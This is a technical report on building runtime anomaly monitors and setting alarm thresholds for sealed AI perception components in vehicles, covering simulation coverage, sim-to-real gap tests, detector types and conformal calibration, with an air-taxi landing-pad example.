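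Each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. At that rate, the air-taxi operator's 11,520 runs would take 24 days, so choosing informative runs can save a lot of time. But the resulting sample is deliberately full of borderline cases, so the operator would have to reweight it before using it to represent normal service.

The results depended heavily on how far the researchers allowed the aircraft to stray. With a limit of 30 feet, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, mostly those that started left of the centreline, and at 50 feet all did. Time of day also mattered in the 2022 study, where performance with a 40-foot limit was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than those in the training set, and later the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway.

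The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square in different parts of the image. The square made little difference in many positions, but it caused failures near the horizon and the front wheel. A monitor that stopped the aircraft for any spot of dirt would therefore raise many needless alarms.

A second program, R2U2, turns such findings into checks that run while the aircraft is moving. The table lists some from the 2024 paper, which compares two networks for the same task.

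| Finding from the simulations | Runtime check |
|---|---|
| Performance depends on the time of day | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. |
| Some starting positions and headings lead to failure | Start within the safe region |
| Dirt in certain areas affects one network more than the other | Switch networks when dirt appears there |
| Each network is more accurate on one side of the centreline | Use the better network for the current side |

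Other checks follow from how the system should behave. For instance, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump, and the aircraft must not keep heading towards the runway's edge when it is already close. Many of the rules include a time limit, because short deviations are harmless and flagging them would cause too many false alarms. In the 2023 conference version, one rule for switching networks requires the image to have been too fuzzy for 10 seconds and the replacement network to have been inactive for the previous 20 seconds, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth.

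The final monitor consists of readable rules rather than a trained anomaly detector. This fits the ECSS advice against guarding one learned model with another, and shows that simulations can be useful even to an integrator who follows it. There is little evidence that the monitor works, though. He and colleagues call their results initial, and neither paper gives a false-alarm rate or the proportion of failures the monitor catches. The time-of-day rule also looks lenient, because He and Schumann found that performance dropped after 2 p.m., half an hour before the permitted period ends.

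The researchers had more information than a buyer would. They received the networks already trained, but they could also examine the training images, which explained the failures in the morning and afternoon. A buyer could have found those failures with the same runs but might have had to guess at the cause. The study also avoided the simulation gap, because the networks were both trained and tested on X-Plane images. The air-taxi operator's detector was probably trained on photographs, so it may behave differently on rendered images than it does above a real pad.

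### Measuring the simulation gap

The operator can estimate this difference with a fairly small set of real recordings. For example, it could film 40 approaches with staff standing on the pad and compare them with 1,000 simulated runs under the same conditions. If the conditions differed, the comparison might only show that the field trials had better weather.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one measurement at a time, such as each run's average sharpness. For every possible value x, it finds the proportion of runs at or below x in each set, and takes the largest difference:

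D = max |F_sim(x) − F_field(x)|

With 1,000 simulated and 40 real runs, D must exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test could therefore miss a moderate difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. If the operator mistakenly treated all the frames as independent, the threshold would fall to about 0.02, and differences that chance could easily produce would count as significant.

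The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of test. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), by the defence company Thales and the AI firm Faculty, examines acoustic images in which a classifier has to detect a particular object. Only 28 real images contained the object, so the team rendered more and used a neural network to make them look realistic. They compared the average frequency of the patterns in the images, which is low when broad shapes dominate and high when there is a lot of fine detail or noise. The synthetic images had much lower values than the real ones, and more uniform textures. The paper notes that such differences don't necessarily make synthetic data useless for training. However, an anomaly detector trained on these images could mistake the extra noise in real ones for a fault.

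The team then trained classifiers on different mixtures of data and tested each on real and synthetic images. Each score below combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, with more weight on recall.

| Training data | Score on real images | Score on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Real only | 0.74 | 0.83 |

An organisation that tested the first classifier only on synthetic images would have thought it nearly perfect. The exact scores on real images are uncertain because so few of them contained the object. The team made over a thousand altered copies of them for training, but these copies, like neighbouring frames from one run, add little independent evidence.

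Another approach is to train a classifier to tell simulated recordings from real ones. If it does no better than guessing on runs it hasn't seen, it has found no usable difference. Suppose the operator keeps back 10 real and 10 simulated runs for this test. Guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence of a gap. Thales found something similar when it plotted its object classifier's internal representations of the training images, which separated by source as well as by whether the images contained the object.

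Unlike a test on one measurement, a classifier can detect differences in combinations of measurements, but it may be too sensitive. It could identify every rendered frame from a faint pattern that has no effect on the person detector. The operator will learn more by giving the classifier the same information the monitor receives, such as sharpness, box size and confidence, instead of the raw pixels.

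Neither method shows directly whether the component behaves the same way in both settings. For that, the operator can recreate particular real scenes in the simulator and compare the component's outputs. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, did this with a detector that finds rocks in images of lunar-like terrain. They paired each real rock with its simulated copy, calculated the IoU of the detector's best box for each, and averaged the differences:

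IPD = (1/N) Σ |IoU_real,i − IoU_sim,i|

The pairing reveals differences that averages can hide. Suppose the air-taxi operator's detector scores 0.8 for a standing person and 0.2 for a crouching one in real images, and the reverse in simulation. The average is 0.5 in both settings, but the IPD is 0.6. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, compare distributions of performance instead, which is more practical when an operator can't recreate scenes exactly.

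Chen and Negrut used their measure, IPD, to choose between two ways of calculating how light reflects from the ground. With a detector trained on real images, a general-purpose method gave an IPD of 0.23, while one based on a model from planetary science gave 0.32. The more specialised method was therefore worse for this detector. The air-taxi operator could compare simulators in the same way, provided it used the component it had bought.

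*C-DFF* (2026) presents a method for comparing a model's responses to matched real and synthetic road scenes, and warns that misaligned pairs inflate the measured gap. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares the evidence a model relies on as well as its outputs, because a model could give the same answer in both settings for different reasons.

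A simple agreement rate can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a test in which researchers recreated 53 simulated car interiors in a real vehicle. The system under test was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89 per cent of the features compared. However, if a system were right 90 per cent of the time in each setting, the agreement rate would be 82 per cent even if its mistakes in the two settings were unrelated. The operator should therefore look separately at the cases where the component failed in at least one setting.

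Studies of driving systems use all these kinds of comparison. Of the 235 that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues mapped, 132 compared simulation directly with reality or used matched cases, 65 compared quantities or distributions, and 16 had no substantive evaluation. These studies test driving systems, however, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how a simulation gap affects a monitor's alarms. The operator can measure this by running the trained anomaly detector on the field recordings. If 1 per cent of simulated runs raise an alarm but 10 of the 40 real ones do, the operator will have to improve the simulator or recalibrate the detector on field data.

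A small field sample can still mislead if it covers only some of the conditions. In the 2025 model-car experiments, the simulated car's right turns were 0.16 metres tighter than the real car's, but its left turns were 0.81 metres tighter. The researchers suspected that the simulation had been calibrated on right turns. Similarly, an air-taxi operator that films only concrete pads at midday could end up with a simulation that is inaccurate for grass in low sun.

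## Building the detector

Once the air-taxi operator has filtered its simulated nominal set and compared it with field recordings, it can train the anomaly detector. The operator has to choose whether to score the component's input images, how well the outputs match those images, or how the outputs change over time. This choice limits which failures the detector can detect, however much data the operator has.

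The operator can follow published methods, with simulated data in place of the component's training data, but can't assume it will get the same accuracy.

### Autoencoders

A neural network trained to tell kittens from puppies will label a picture of a kumquat as one or the other. Bui and Marks (2020) use this example in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* to explain why a classifier's inputs need screening. Adding a category for everything else would take an impractically large set of images, so they use an autoencoder instead.

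An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt images are as close as possible to the originals. The short list can't hold every detail of every possible image, so the network comes to rely on regularities in its training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

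s(x) = √Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original image and x̂ᵢ is its value in the rebuilt one.

Bui and Marks trained a classifier and an autoencoder on the same 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the score can range from 0 to 28. The score averaged about 2.4 on new digits and about 7.9 on pictures of clothing. Digits and clothing look very different, so this was a much easier test than distinguishing a landing pad in ordinary light from one in light that causes the component to make errors.

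The air-taxi operator would train its autoencoder in three steps:

1. Shrink the rendered frames to a fixed size.
2. Train the autoencoder on the training runs, and stop when the error on a few held-back runs no longer falls.
3. Score the calibration runs to find the normal range of scores, which the operator needs for setting the alarm threshold.

None of these steps involves the component, so the operator could finish them before the supplier delivers it. For the same reason, the score contains no information about what the component can handle, and two person detectors from different suppliers would get the same alarms.

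If the compressed list is too long, the autoencoder can copy almost any image, so it gives unfamiliar ones low scores. If the list is too short, the autoencoder blurs ordinary details such as gravel, so it gives nominal images high scores.

Even a well-chosen network can miss small objects. Suppose a frame has 1,000 × 1,000 grey pixels and the autoencoder is normally off by 0.05 in each. The squared errors add up to 2,500, and the square root of that sum gives a score of 50. If a toolbox left on the pad covers 20 × 20 pixels and the autoencoder fails to rebuild it, with an error of 0.5 in each of those 400 pixels, the score rises only to about 51. Ordinary variation could hide a change of 2 per cent. If the operator instead scores each 20 × 20 square separately and keeps the highest result, the toolbox raises the score from 1 to 10.

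Some unfamiliar images also get low scores. Bui and Marks describe the training images as lying on a surface within the space of all possible images, and the score as a rough distance from that surface. An unrelated image can happen to lie close to it, so a low score doesn't prove that an image is nominal.

Researchers have used this approach to monitor self-driving cars for several years. SelfOracle, from 2020, reconstructs the camera images that a driving network receives and analyses the reconstruction errors as a time series to predict failures. DeepGuard uses reconstruction error to prevent collisions with other vehicles at the roadside, and Borg and colleagues built a similar detector for an automatic emergency brake. DeepRoad instead measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest ones in the training set. Sharifi and colleagues, who list these methods, object that the developers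 didn't measure the methods' delay or computing load.

### Variational autoencoders and deep SVDD

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single compressed list with a range of plausible ones. For each image, the encoder, which does the compressing, returns a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the list. The decoder then rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from those ranges. Training maximises

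E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the image and z is the list of compressed values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder's distribution q for straying from a fixed distribution p, usually a normal distribution. The penalty encourages an orderly arrangement of compressed values, so that values close to those of a familiar image also decode into something plausible.

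Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, use the random draws to make the detector more reliable. They rebuild each camera frame several times, calculate the squared error for each attempt, and use all the errors to decide whether to raise an alarm. An unfamiliar frame should produce large errors in most attempts, while a familiar one might produce a large error occasionally.

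Rebuilding an image is a roundabout way to find out whether it is familiar. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network φ specifically for anomaly detection. It turns each image into a point in space, and training pulls the points for nominal images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

Here n is the number of training images, Wₗ contains the weights in layer l of the network, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖².

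This training can produce a useless network that sends every image to c. To prevent this, engineers leave out the constants, or bias terms, that would let the network return c regardless of the image. They also avoid activation functions with an upper or lower limit. They set c to the average of the untrained network's outputs.

Deep SVDD takes less compute to run than a VAE because it has no decoder, but its alarms are harder to investigate. An engineer can display an autoencoder's errors as an image and see which part of the pad looked strange, whereas a distance from c doesn't show which part of the frame caused the alarm.

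Cai and Koutsoukos evaluated their approach in three settings:

- An emergency braking system had to estimate the distance to an obstacle in increasingly heavy rain.
- An attacker painted lines on the road to divert a self-driving car.
- A network estimated a car's changes of direction from real images, taken in various weather and traffic conditions.

The researchers report very few false alarms, a detection delay of less than a second in the braking case, and running times comparable to those of the monitored components. The results don't show how well a detector trained on simulated images works with a real camera. The researchers trained each detector on the component's own training data, and the first two settings existed only in the CARLA driving simulator.

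They shuffle all the training examples before splitting them into training and calibration sets. The operator should instead put all the examples from a run in the same set.

An image detector can still raise alarms about details that don't matter. Cai and Koutsoukos note that a VAE may rebuild fine detail poorly even when that detail has no effect on the component. Their solution is to weight each pixel's error by its influence on the component's output:

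s(x) = Σ (wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ))²

Their methods for calculating the weights wᵢ use values inside the component, which a buyer can't see. The operator could instead estimate the weights by covering one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. With a 10 × 10 grid, this takes 100 extra runs per frame, or 1,000 a second at the camera's normal rate. That is probably too many during a landing, but the operator could do this beforehand to find which parts of typical frames matter.

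The simulation gap also causes false alarms. A VAE or deep SVDD network trained on rendered frames might react to a faint texture in every real frame. If most of the operator's 40 field recordings get high scores, the operator can add some of them to the training data and keep the rest for calibration. The operator can also train the detector on measurements such as brightness and sharpness, which leave out much of the rendering detail.

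### Residuals between expected and actual outputs

Input detectors can't recognise a wrong answer to a familiar image. For that, the operator can build a model g that predicts the component's output from other information x, and score the difference between the actual output y and the prediction. This difference is the residual:

r = y − g(x)

The freight-yard tractor is a simple example because its camera looks forward. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 800 pixels and a laser scanner measures the distance to each object. A worker who is 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away should appear 800 × 1.7 / 20 = 68 pixels tall. In the simulated nominal set, the heights of the component's boxes differ from the predicted heights with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

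If the component draws a 110-pixel box around this worker, the residual is 42 pixels, or 8.4 standard deviations. An input detector would not flag an image of a worker in a yard. A fixed limit on box height would also accept 110 pixels, which is the correct height for the same worker at about 12 metres. The monitor can detect the error only by comparing the box height with the worker's distance.

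In this example g is a formula, and the simulations supply only the normal spread of the residuals. Where no formula exists, the integrator can train g:

1. Fit g to pairs of x and y from the training runs, by minimising the squared residuals.
2. Apply g to nominal runs that it hasn't seen, because residuals on its own training data would be too small.
3. Calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of those residuals.
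4. Score each new residual with the formula s = √((r − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m)).

With one output, the score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the covariance matrix accounts for errors that tend to occur together. Suppose boxes that are too tall are usually also too wide, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors. A box two standard deviations too tall and two too wide scores 2.1, but if it is two too narrow instead, it scores 6.3, because that combination is much rarer.

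This detector needs less data than one that works on images. The covariance matrix for four outputs contains only ten different numbers, so a few hundred independent runs might be enough to estimate it. The integrator also needs to check whether the spread depends on the conditions. For example, 12.5 centimetres of body height cover 5 pixels at 20 metres but 10 pixels at 10 metres. If the tractor used 5 pixels at every distance, a worker 1.5 metres tall would score 3.2 at 10 metres instead of 1.6, and short workers might keep stopping the tractor. The company could estimate the spread separately for each range of distances, or convert the residuals to metres.

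Posture causes a similar problem. A correct box around a crouching worker 0.9 metres tall would be 36 pixels high at 20 metres and score 6.4. Adding crouching workers to the calibration data would lower that score, but it would also widen the spread of the residuals, which would hide other errors. A better model treats the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one for standing workers and one for crouching ones.

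The main weakness is that when the component misses a person, it produces no box, so there is no residual. The company could train g to count the people in each image, but g would then be another person detector with its own mistakes. A residual is most useful when g uses data that the component doesn't, such as data from the laser scanner. Engineers have long used residuals to find faults in machinery, but no published study appears to test this version on a bought AI component.

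### Comparing the component with itself

An operator with no independent measurement can use the component as its own reference. In the method from *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, an autoencoder reconstructs each input, and the component processes both the original and the reconstruction. If the component is a classifier, the monitor raises an alarm when the two classes differ, so no threshold is needed. If the component returns a number, the score is the difference between the two outputs, which is easier to interpret than a reconstruction error because it has the same units as the output.

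The developers tested the method on time-series classification and on simulated data from a catalyst in a car's exhaust system, adding faults such as noise and delays. A buyer can use the method without access to the component's internals, but the autoencoder needs a substitute for the training data, and the component has to run twice on every input. The method also ignores unusual details that don't affect the component's output, without calculating pixel weights.

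People who appear small in the frame could cause false alarms at the landing pad. From a height of 50 metres, someone standing on the pad might be only 8 pixels wide. If the autoencoder blurs them away, the component will find them in the original frame but not in the reconstruction. The method also misses errors that the component makes on both versions. If it overlooks a crouching person in both, its outputs match and the monitor raises no alarm.

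### Adversarial autoencoders

For classifiers, an autoencoder can model the image and its label together. In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues use an encoder that returns a label and a compressed description of everything else, such as the style of a handwritten digit. The decoder rebuilds the image from both. If an image of a 3 has the label 8, the decoder should produce something closer to an 8, so the reconstruction error should be large.

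Training alternates between three tasks:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to rebuild the training images.
2. Another network, called the discriminator, learns to tell the compressed descriptions from random draws from a normal distribution, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.
3. The encoder learns to predict the correct labels.

The researchers measured how well the detectors' scores separated normal from abnormal examples, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on black-and-white handwritten digits reached at least 0.998 on digits with coloured backgrounds and on photographs of house numbers. Results were worse for classes missing from the training data, ranging from about 0.94 in the easiest of three tests to 0.68 in the hardest. In a final experiment, on non-image data, the result was also about 0.68.

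The detector was therefore nearly perfect on images that looked obviously different, but a simpler input detector might also have caught those. There is less evidence that modelling the label helps. In these experiments the autoencoder also classified the images, whereas a buyer would have to give the decoder the label from a separate, sealed component. The buyer would also need a labelled training set. A simulator can provide the labels because it has a record of what is in every scene.

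### Checking against a second perception system

A second perception system can also replace g. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with two open-source models, one that finds objects in camera images and one that uses a laser scanner. A function monitor compares the class, distance and size of the objects the two models report, with tolerances based on a hazard analysis. It considers only objects in a safety zone around the car, because the sensors cover different areas and comparing every object would cause many needless alarms. The zone's size and shape depend on the car's speed and steering angle.

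In one test, the researchers stuck a poster of a car to a box and put it on the road. The camera model reported a truck, but the laser model didn't report any vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could detect that one was wrong but couldn't identify which. The full design uses a majority vote, which requires at least three models.

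A separate anomaly monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to detect unfamiliar camera images. It stopped the car when a person lay down in the car's path, because the training data didn't include that posture. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

A buyer can't copy that last step, because it can't retrain a sealed component. The air-taxi operator should instead run the component on many similar scenes and add them to the nominal set only if the component handles them well.

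Aslam and colleagues describe their car park tests as qualitative and don't give detection or false-alarm rates. Their design includes a switch to a simpler perception system that finds objects by their shape, but they haven't yet tested it.

### Detectors for sequences

Some faults are visible only over several frames. Suppose the landing-pad component's confidence in a person standing still alternates between 0.9 and 0.6. Both values are normal on their own, since the component gives about 0.9 to people who are standing and 0.6 to people who are lying down, but repeatedly switching between them is abnormal when the person stays standing.

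A simple sequence detector predicts each output from the previous k outputs and scores the error:

sₜ = |yₜ − g(yₜ₋ₖ, …, yₜ₋₁)|

If confidence normally stays within about 0.05 of the prediction, a sudden drop from 0.9 to 0.6 stands out. If confidence instead falls by 0.01 per frame, it takes 30 frames to reach 0.6, and the error may never exceed 0.01, so the detector can miss the decline. A frozen output is even easier to predict and can get a score of zero, so the operator still needs a simple rule to catch frozen outputs, like the one in NASA's runway monitor.

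A sequence detector has to train on complete runs, because gaps left by filtering would teach it to accept sudden jumps.

Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, apply a more elaborate method to self-driving cars. Tracking software turns the sensor data into a list of road users, with each one's position, speed and direction over time. The monitor uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting hidden parts of its input in compressed form:

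1. The training software blanks out four random moments in a road user's track.
2. An encoder converts the incomplete track into 32 numbers for each moment, and a small predictor estimates the numbers for the hidden moments.
3. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first encoder's, processes the complete track.
4. Training reduces the difference between the estimates and the second encoder's results.

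The moving average helps to prevent a collapse in which both encoders return the same numbers for every track. After training, only the first encoder is needed. For each of the 32 numbers, the monitor keeps the highest value over the track. A standard outlier method then compares these 32 maxima with those of the training tracks. The main method uses the angles between lines drawn from one point to pairs of other points. An outlier lies to one side of the rest, so these angles vary little.

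Fertig and colleagues used 18,253 tracks from real traffic for training and 3,841 for testing. They created anomalies by adding about 5 metres per second to a road user's speed at a single moment. The table compares the encoded tracks with the original ones, with the same outlier method applied to both.

| False-alarm rate | Anomalies found from original tracks | Anomalies found from encoded tracks |
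|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 52.9% |

The encoder clearly helped, but the monitor missed more than three quarters of the errors at the lower false-alarm rate. Catching 95 per cent of them would mean false alarms on about 53 per cent of normal tracks. The test also omitted an obvious comparison, a simple limit on acceleration, which might have caught many of the errors. The data contained two readings a second, so the added error implied an acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling object.

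An integrator could use this method with a sealed component because the method needs only the tracked objects. The encoder is small, with about 450,000 adjustable values. However, each track had to contain at least eight readings, which took about four seconds to collect. Fertig and colleagues intend the system mainly to flag unusual cases for later analysis, so the delay matters less than it would for an aircraft about to land.

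### Forecasting a safety metric

The monitor from Sharifi and colleagues forecasts a safety metric, such as the aircraft's drift from the runway centreline compared with the permitted drift. Its forecasting model g has the form

ŷ(t+1 … t+h) = g(y(t−k … t), o(t−k … t), x)

where y is the safety metric, o is the component's output and x describes conditions such as the time of day. The model looks back k time steps and forecasts the next h. The monitor gives a warning if any value in the forecast reaches zero, the point at which the vehicle breaks its safety limit.

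To forecast a range instead of a single value, three of the four models they compared train with a quantile loss:

L = q × max(0, y − ŷ) + (1 − q) × max(0, ŷ − y)

With q = 0.5, the loss penalises forecasts equally for being too low or too high, so the model learns the median. With q = 0.995, it penalises a forecast that is too low 199 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The model therefore learns a pessimistic value that the real metric should exceed only about 1 time in 200.

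For their runway case, Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxi runs averaging 200 seconds. They chose the starting positions, headings, times of day and cloud cover to spread the runs evenly over the possible conditions. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side of the real centreline. The lane-keeping case used existing recordings of 31 simulated laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The researchers cut these into short episodes, which gave them less than 1 per cent as much data as in the runway case.

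They tested four forecasting models: a basic sequence-to-sequence network, MQCNN, DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). TFT was the best overall at predicting violations three seconds ahead. Its results are below, including the precision and recall of its violation warnings.

| Safety limit | Median forecast: precision / recall | Pessimistic forecast (q = 0.995): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
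| Aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.93 |
| Car within 5 metres of the lane's centreline | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.99 |

The pessimistic forecast caught almost every violation of the distance limits, but more than two thirds of its heading warnings were false. When the forecast was extended from three seconds to 12, TFT's recall fell and DeepAR became the most accurate model, although neither matched TFT's three-second results.

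These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would handle a new run. The researchers trained the models on the first part of each recording and tested them on the last part, so the training data already included each run's conditions. If an aircraft had been following the wrong line for a minute, predicting that it would continue for three more seconds was fairly easy.

DeepAR's results support this interpretation. It uses only the past values of the safety metric and the operating conditions, not the component's outputs. Its pessimistic forecast still predicted nearly every violation of the runway distance limit, but with more false alarms than TFT. Much of the warning must therefore have come from the aircraft's measured position rather than the behaviour of the learned component.

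TFT took about 2 milliseconds per forecast and used at most 700 megabytes of memory, less than a fifth of the total on a small onboard computer such as the Jetson Nano. But the researchers ran the models on a data-centre processor, so forecasts would probably take longer on a vehicle.

The air-taxi operator would struggle to use this method for its main hazard. The obvious safety metric depends on whether someone is on the pad, and that information is available in the simulator but not on the aircraft. The operator could train a model to infer it from the component's outputs, but if the component consistently missed a person, that model would miss them too. Forecasting works better where another sensor can measure the danger, as satellite positioning does on the runway.

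### Choosing a detector

A residual based on box size and height is a good starting point for the landing pad. It needs little computing power, and an engineer can explain each alarm. The operator could add an image detector for unfamiliar scenes and a sequence detector for flickering outputs, but each would add false alarms, as Dario and colleagues found when they combined three monitors. The operator should add a detector only if it catches a failure on the hazard list that the others miss.

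| Detector | Failures it suits | Access needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs:** autoencoder or VAE | Blur, dirt, unusual light, unfamiliar objects | Component's inputs | One network pass per frame; more for a VAE that rebuilds each frame several times |
| **Inputs:** deep SVDD | Similar to an autoencoder | Component's inputs | One encoder pass per frame |
| **Inputs and outputs:** residual | Outputs that don't fit another measurement, such as distance | Component's outputs and a separate measurement | Very low if g is a formula or a small model |
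| **Inputs and outputs:** original and reconstruction | Unusual inputs that change the answer | Ability to run the component twice | An autoencoder pass and a second run of the component |
| **Inputs and outputs:** adversarial autoencoder | Unfamiliar inputs; possibly labels that don't fit the input | Inputs, output labels and labelled training examples | An encoder pass and one or more decoder passes |
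| **Inputs and outputs:** second perception system | Objects that only one system reports | Outputs of both systems, and usually a second sensor | A complete second model |
| **Sequences:** joint-embedding monitor | Jumps and unusual movement | Tracked objects | About 14 million operations per track, plus the outlier method |
| **Sequences:** safety metric forecasting | An approaching breach of a stated limit | Outputs, operating conditions and a live measurement of the safety metric | About 2 milliseconds on a data-centre processor |

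## Setting the alarm threshold

Whichever detector the air-taxi operator builds, someone has to decide how high a score should stop a landing. One obvious choice is a threshold that only 1 per cent of nominal frames exceed. This sounds strict, but the camera supplies 36,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would raise about 360 false alarms in every hour of operation. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 10-second approach would be

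1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

and nearly two thirds of normal landings would end in a needless fallback.

High scores tend to cluster within an approach, so fewer approaches would contain one than if the frames were independent. If all 100 frames in an approach always had the same score, the alarm rate would be 1 per cent per approach. The true rate is probably between 1 and 63 per cent, and the operator can't work it out from the per-frame rate alone.

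*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on a monitored system, calculates that its threshold's false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per 10-second interval amounts to about one false alarm every three hours.

### Calibrating on whole approaches

Conformal calibration sets the false-alarm rate for a whole approach, and the operator doesn't need to know how the frames are correlated. It has four steps:

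1. Simulate n nominal approaches that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score every frame, and keep only the highest score from each approach.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the kth smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the target false-alarm rate.

During a landing, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any frame's score exceeds the threshold.

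Suppose the operator simulates 2,000 approaches and accepts a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of landings. Then 2,001 × 0.995 = 1,990.995, so the threshold is the 1,991st smallest score. If a new nominal approach is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/2,001, or just under 0.5 per cent. The argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

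Robotics researchers often calibrate in this way. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, smooth each run's scores before taking the maximum, so brief spikes count for less. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves that the bound covers a false alarm at any point in a new run, if the run is no longer than the calibration runs. Run length matters because the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm when an aircraft hovers over the pad for 30 seconds than when it makes a 10-second approach.

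The calibration runs should therefore resemble real landings. The operator should simulate 2,000 complete descents, with each condition occurring as often as the operator expects in service, rather than reuse the evenly spread training runs. At 10 seconds each, the descents would take about five and a half hours in real time.

A single threshold can be too lenient for part of the descent. If scores are normally higher at 50 metres, where people look small, those frames will determine the threshold, and a suspicious score at 20 metres may stay below it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run. It calculates the average score at each moment from some of the calibration runs, then uses the rest to find how far the score may rise above that average in a nominal run. The air-taxi operator could do the same with height in place of time.

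An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in some conditions. If painted metal accounts for 2 per cent of landings but all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.5 per cent means a quarter of landings on painted metal set off a false alarm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends calibrating each group separately when the rate has to hold within every group. The operator knows the surface of every pad in advance, so it could store four thresholds, each based on its own set of simulated descents.

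### How many runs the threshold needs

If the target is too strict for the number of runs, the formula requires a score higher than any recorded. A target of α needs at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 199 for a target of 0.5 per cent. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the minimum for its 5 per cent target, 19 successful runs for each task, so the threshold is the highest score among them.

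The minimum gives an unreliable threshold because the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular set may contain unusually low scores, making the threshold too low. If the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is the number of places in the ranking that trigger an alarm. The table uses this distribution to show how much the rate could vary.

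| Calibration runs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded by 1 calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Highest score | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 199 | Highest score | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 999 | 995th smallest | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,991st smallest | 0.5% | 0.8% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests using about 1,000 calibration runs for most purposes. In the paper's example, where the target error rate is 10 per cent, this usually gives an actual rate between 8 and 12 per cent. For a detector with a target false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, only about five of the 1,000 runs score above the threshold, so the actual rate can differ from the target by a much larger proportion.

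### What the simulation gap does to the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the new approach is exchangeable with the calibration approaches, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of any sequence of scores. Independent runs from one simulator are exchangeable if their settings are drawn in the same way, but a real approach is exchangeable with them only if the simulator reproduces everything that affects the score.

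Two studies of spacecraft show how badly the assumption can fail. In both, a network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image, and conformal calibration puts a region around the estimate that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrated these regions on 1,000 synthetic images, with a target of 90 per cent. On real images, the regions for one version of the network contained the true orientation only 9 to 13 per cent of the time under a sunlamp, and 21 to 27 per cent under a lightbox. Reaching 90 per cent under the sunlamp would require a region covering about 78 per cent of all possible orientations, which would be useless for navigation.

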